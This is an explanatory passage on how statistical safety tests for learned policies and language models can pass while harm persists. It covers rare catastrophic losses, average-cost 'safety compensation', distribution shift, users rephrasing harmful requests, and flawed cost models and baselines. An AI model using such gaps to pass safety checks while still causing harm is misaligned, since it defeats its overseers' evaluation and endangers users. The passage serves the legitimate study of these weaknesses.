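The tests in this literature usually measure the average of one recorded reward and rely on future cases resembling past ones. A policy can pass such a test and still do serious harm, even if the test is protected from tampering.

### Rare losses

Suppose a new dose raises the hospital's recovery rate from 50% to 60% but kills one patient in 10,000, which the usual dose never does. The hospital scores a recovery as 1, no recovery as 0 and a death as −100, so the mean is 0.59 for the new dose and 0.50 for the usual one. A trial with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of containing no deaths. In that case the average is about 0.60, subtracting 0.025 for Student's t-test gives a lower bound of 0.57, and the dose passes. The bound is correct, because the true mean is 0.59, but the dose will kill about 100 of the next million patients.

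If a death counted as −2,000, the true mean would be 0.40 and the dose should fail. The t-test would still approve it in about 90% of trials, although its permitted error rate is 5%. A bound is usually too low when the sample misses a few very large importance weights, but it is too high when the sample misses a few very large losses.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error because it accounts for the whole range of possible outcomes. If each death is scored as −100, a test based on the inequality would need about 1.9 million patients to certify the new dose, and about 190 of them would die. The test would then approve the dose because the dose has a higher mean return.

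A hospital that wants to prevent such deaths needs a different measure, such as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which researchers call conditional value at risk. This average is 0 for the usual dose and −1 for the new one, so a rule against lowering it would exclude the new dose.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to bound such measures using records from another policy. Their method, UnO, estimates the probability that the candidate's return is at most v:

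F(v) = (sum of the importance weights of all records with a return of at most v) / n.

It puts confidence limits on F at several values of v and divides δ among them. F can't fall as v rises, so these limits also bound it at every other value. Together they form a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound on the mean, the median or a tail average is the lowest value that any distribution within the band would give. All these bounds hold at once if the band contains F.

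Tail bounds need a lot of data. After 1,000 patients without a death, the hospital can't rule out a death rate of 0.3% at 95% confidence, so its lower bound on the average of the worst 1% is about −30. Even if no patient ever died, it would need about 30,000 patients to raise this bound to −1, and 300,000 to raise it to −0.1.

In simulations, UnO's bounds on variance and tail averages took more data to tighten than its bounds on the median. Its bounds on the mean were about as tight as those from a method designed only for the mean. A version based on the statistical bootstrap was much tighter, but it can't account for deaths missing from the records. Like importance sampling, UnO has difficulty with long tasks, and Chandak and colleagues left its use for improving policies to later work.

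Du and colleagues, who proposed GenCB, included risk in an online learner by giving each arm the score

ρ × mean reward − variance of the reward,

where ρ is the weight on the mean. The same score for all the rewards received so far must stay above 1 − α times the baseline's score. The baseline pays a constant reward, but switching between it and other arms makes the learner's rewards vary. To ensure that playing the baseline still adds to the budget, the theorem requires ρ to be greater than 2/(αμ0).

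With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ρ must be greater than 40. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so even the largest possible variance lowers an arm's score by less than a 0.0063 drop in mean reward would. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise would score higher than one that always gives 0.5. The constraint therefore gives little protection against variance. In simulations, the learner stayed close to the baseline's score in early rounds, while an unconstrained learner fell below it. But some of these tests used ρ = 10, which is too small for the theorem to apply at any of the conservative levels tested.

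Rare failures are harder to detect in language models, because developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if none appears in the test, and then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries.

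Suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the exponent is then about −1.7, a chance of about 2%.

Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 queries, based on 900 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time. The method gives no limit on the chance of a serious underestimate, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

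### Harm to one group or on one measure

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new rule changes the recovery rate from 50% to 56% for 90% of patients and to 30% for the other 10%. The overall rate rises to 53.4%, so the rule will pass if the hospital has enough data.

Testing each group separately would reject this rule, but it requires more patients. If a rule adds six points for everyone, an overall test needs about 430 patients for an 80% chance of passing. With δ divided between the two groups, the smaller group alone needs about 540 patients, or about 5,400 in total.

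*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to match the baseline on every measure, within a margin. The user weights the measures, but the weights only determine which of the permitted policies the method selects. The method limits changes as Soft-SPIBB does, and it requires the estimated average advantage over the baseline to be non-negative in every state on each measure. A second version uses importance sampling and held-out records, with an error limit of δ/d for each of d measures.

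The theorem's guarantee is as weak as Soft-SPIBB's. In a simulated task where reaching a goal earned 1,000 points, the tightest limit tested would permit a loss of about 1,000. In practice, both versions kept the share of runs with a loss on any measure below the permitted 10%. A learner that only maximised the weighted sum often failed, even with large datasets.

They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. A second measure charged 10 points for each treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in the same situation. The table shows estimated scores for the clinicians and for learned policies with different weights:

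| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment charge (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, unconstrained | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, constrained | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, constrained | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Rare treatments only, unconstrained | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Rare treatments only, constrained | 76.1 | 0.07 |

The unconstrained learner that optimized only survival doubled the penalty for rare treatments. Ignoring discounting, its survival score would mean that 99% of patients survived, compared with 82% under the clinicians. The difference is more likely to be an estimation error than a real improvement, because the estimates are least reliable for treatments with few examples. In 722 of the 750 situations, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562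 of those situations, and the constrained policy with equal weights recommended them in 93.

With all the weight on survival, the constraints reduced the estimated gain from 33 points to 1.3. Equal weights gave a much better result, but Satija and colleagues describe this as a rare case in which even the unconstrained learner satisfied both constraints. They also warn that the scores are only estimates and the policies are not ready for use in hospitals.

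Multi-Objective SPIBB is a Seldonian algorithm. The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and others introduced in 2019, extends the guarantee used in safe policy improvement to any undesirable behaviour the user defines. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then fine-tune the language model to be helpful while limiting its harmfulness. The t-test's upper bound on average harmfulness over held-out prompts must not exceed a set limit.

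In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed and had an acceptable average cost on a larger set of prompts. A true failure rate of 9% could still produce this result. Since every candidate was acceptable, the trials also don't show whether the test would reject a harmful one.

The constraint on average cost allows harmless answers to compensate for harmful ones. Suppose 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and the other 5% have a cost of 20. The average is −3.75, and with 4,000 prompts the upper bound is −3.64. This is well below a limit of zero, so the model passes even though one answer in 20 is very harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". It describes a model with an acceptable average cost that still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Applying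 the limit to each answer during training reduced the number of unsafe answers. RAD, a newer method by Chittepu and others, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

### When conditions change

Suppose the recovery rate under a new dose has fallen by one point a month, from 65% to 56% over ten months, while the rate under the usual dose has stayed at 55%. The new dose's average over the ten months is 60.5%, so it would pass a test that pools all the data. If the trend continues, its recovery rate will be 54% two months later, below the usual dose's 55%.

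Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test the forecast instead of the past average. Their method, SPIN, searches for a candidate on training data and then takes these steps on held-out data:

1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
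3. Randomly reverse the signs of the curve's errors, add them back to the curve and fit a new one. Many repetitions show how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Do the same for the baseline, and adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

Each bound has an error probability of at most δ/2, but the confidence level holds only as the number of episodes grows large. In a simulated recommendation task, users' interests rose and fell at different speeds. The table compares SPIN with a test that assumed no change. A violation means the chosen policy was worse than the baseline, and the target violation rate was at most 5%.

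| Speed of change | Gain, ordinary test | Violations, ordinary test | Gain, SPIN | Violations, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 19.8% | 0.28 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 15.3% | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 11.9% | 0.18 | 6.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Faster changes made the data noisier and widened the test's confidence bounds, so it kept the baseline more often. When nothing changed, SPIN's extra caution reduced the gain by 27%.

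SPIN assumes that performance follows a smooth trend and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. Chandak and colleagues considered the weaker assumption that the environment changes only slightly between episodes, but this barely limits how much performance can change. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.001 in each set of transition probabilities can change a policy's value by 0.38 from one episode to the next.

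A sudden change, such as a new group of patients, breaks SPIN's assumption. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained diabetes treatment policies on simulated patients. Policies that met the safety constraints in training often violated them on new patients. Filtering out actions that a learned model predicted to be unsafe increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for two of the strongest methods.

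UnO can allow for a sudden change if the user knows how far the distribution of returns may shift. It widens its band by that amount, which can make tail bounds useless. In the hospital example, allowing for a shift of one percentage point means allowing for the possibility that all of the worst 1% of patients die, so the lower bound on their average score falls to −100.

A cumulative budget can also delay the response to a change. Suppose a learner must average at least 0.45 per round. It earns 0.60 per round for 10,000 rounds, and then its policy starts to earn only 0.30. The surplus of 1,500 covers the shortfall for another 10,000 rounds. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can become unsafe before its long-run performance visibly declines. It therefore asks whether an agent can restore safe behaviour within the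 time available.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for language models requires the same mix of prompts in training and use. Users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and prompts that were rare in training may become common.

### A wrong reward or a harmful baseline

More data gives a more precise estimate of the recorded reward, even if that reward is a poor measure of what people want. If a hospital counts every discharge within a week as a recovery, a rule that sends patients home too early will score well, and a larger sample will make it more likely to pass the test for improvement over the baseline.

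Satija and colleagues argue that separate constraints protect users who choose the wrong weights. In the sepsis data, putting all the weight on avoiding rare treatments lowered the unconstrained policy's survival score to 58.3, below the clinicians' 64.8. With the constraints, the score was 76.1. However, the constraints protect only the measures that someone chose to record.

A learned measure of harm can also lack a meaningful zero point. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the more harmful one. The training objective depends only on the difference between the two costs, so costs of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as costs of 1 and −1. If a positive cost means an answer is harmful, both answers are harmful in the first case but only one is in the second. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added training terms that raised the costs of harmful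 answers and lowered those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. Their test uses a cost limit of zero, even though the preference data don't determine where zero falls on the scale.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also criticises cost models based on rankings and instead trains one on answers labelled harmful or harmless. Its cost model agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. A confidence bound on the cost model's average output doesn't account for the remaining disagreements.

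A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline means little if the baseline is harmful. Chandak and colleagues, in their work on UnO, mention loan decisions made under an old policy that used race or gender in ways the law may no longer allow. UnO can use these records to evaluate a policy that ignores such attributes, if the lender knows the old policy's action probabilities. But that doesn't make the old policy a suitable baseline. If it earned 0.50 partly through discrimination and a lawful policy would earn 0.49, a test that requires at least 0.50 would keep the discriminatory policy.

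The baseline may also get worse over time. SPIN compares forecasts for the new policy and the baseline in the same future episode. If the usual dose cures 55% of patients today but will soon cure only 30%, a new dose that would then cure 32% can pass.

An absolute limit on harm avoids comparison with a bad baseline, but rejecting a candidate can still leave a harmful system in place. Suppose at most 1% of answers may be harmful, and the rate is 10% for the existing model and 2% for a candidate. The candidate fails, and the developer may keep the existing model. Chittepu and colleagues assume that "no solution found" is safe and let the developer decide what to use instead.

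*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute limit on expected loss to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The user sets the limit, for example on the share of false claims in medical answers. The method caps the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one. It starts with a low cap and raises it only while the estimated loss, plus an allowance for error, stays within the limit. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the learner wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The guarantee covers only expected loss in an unchanging environment, and the method needs a starting policy that already meets the limit.
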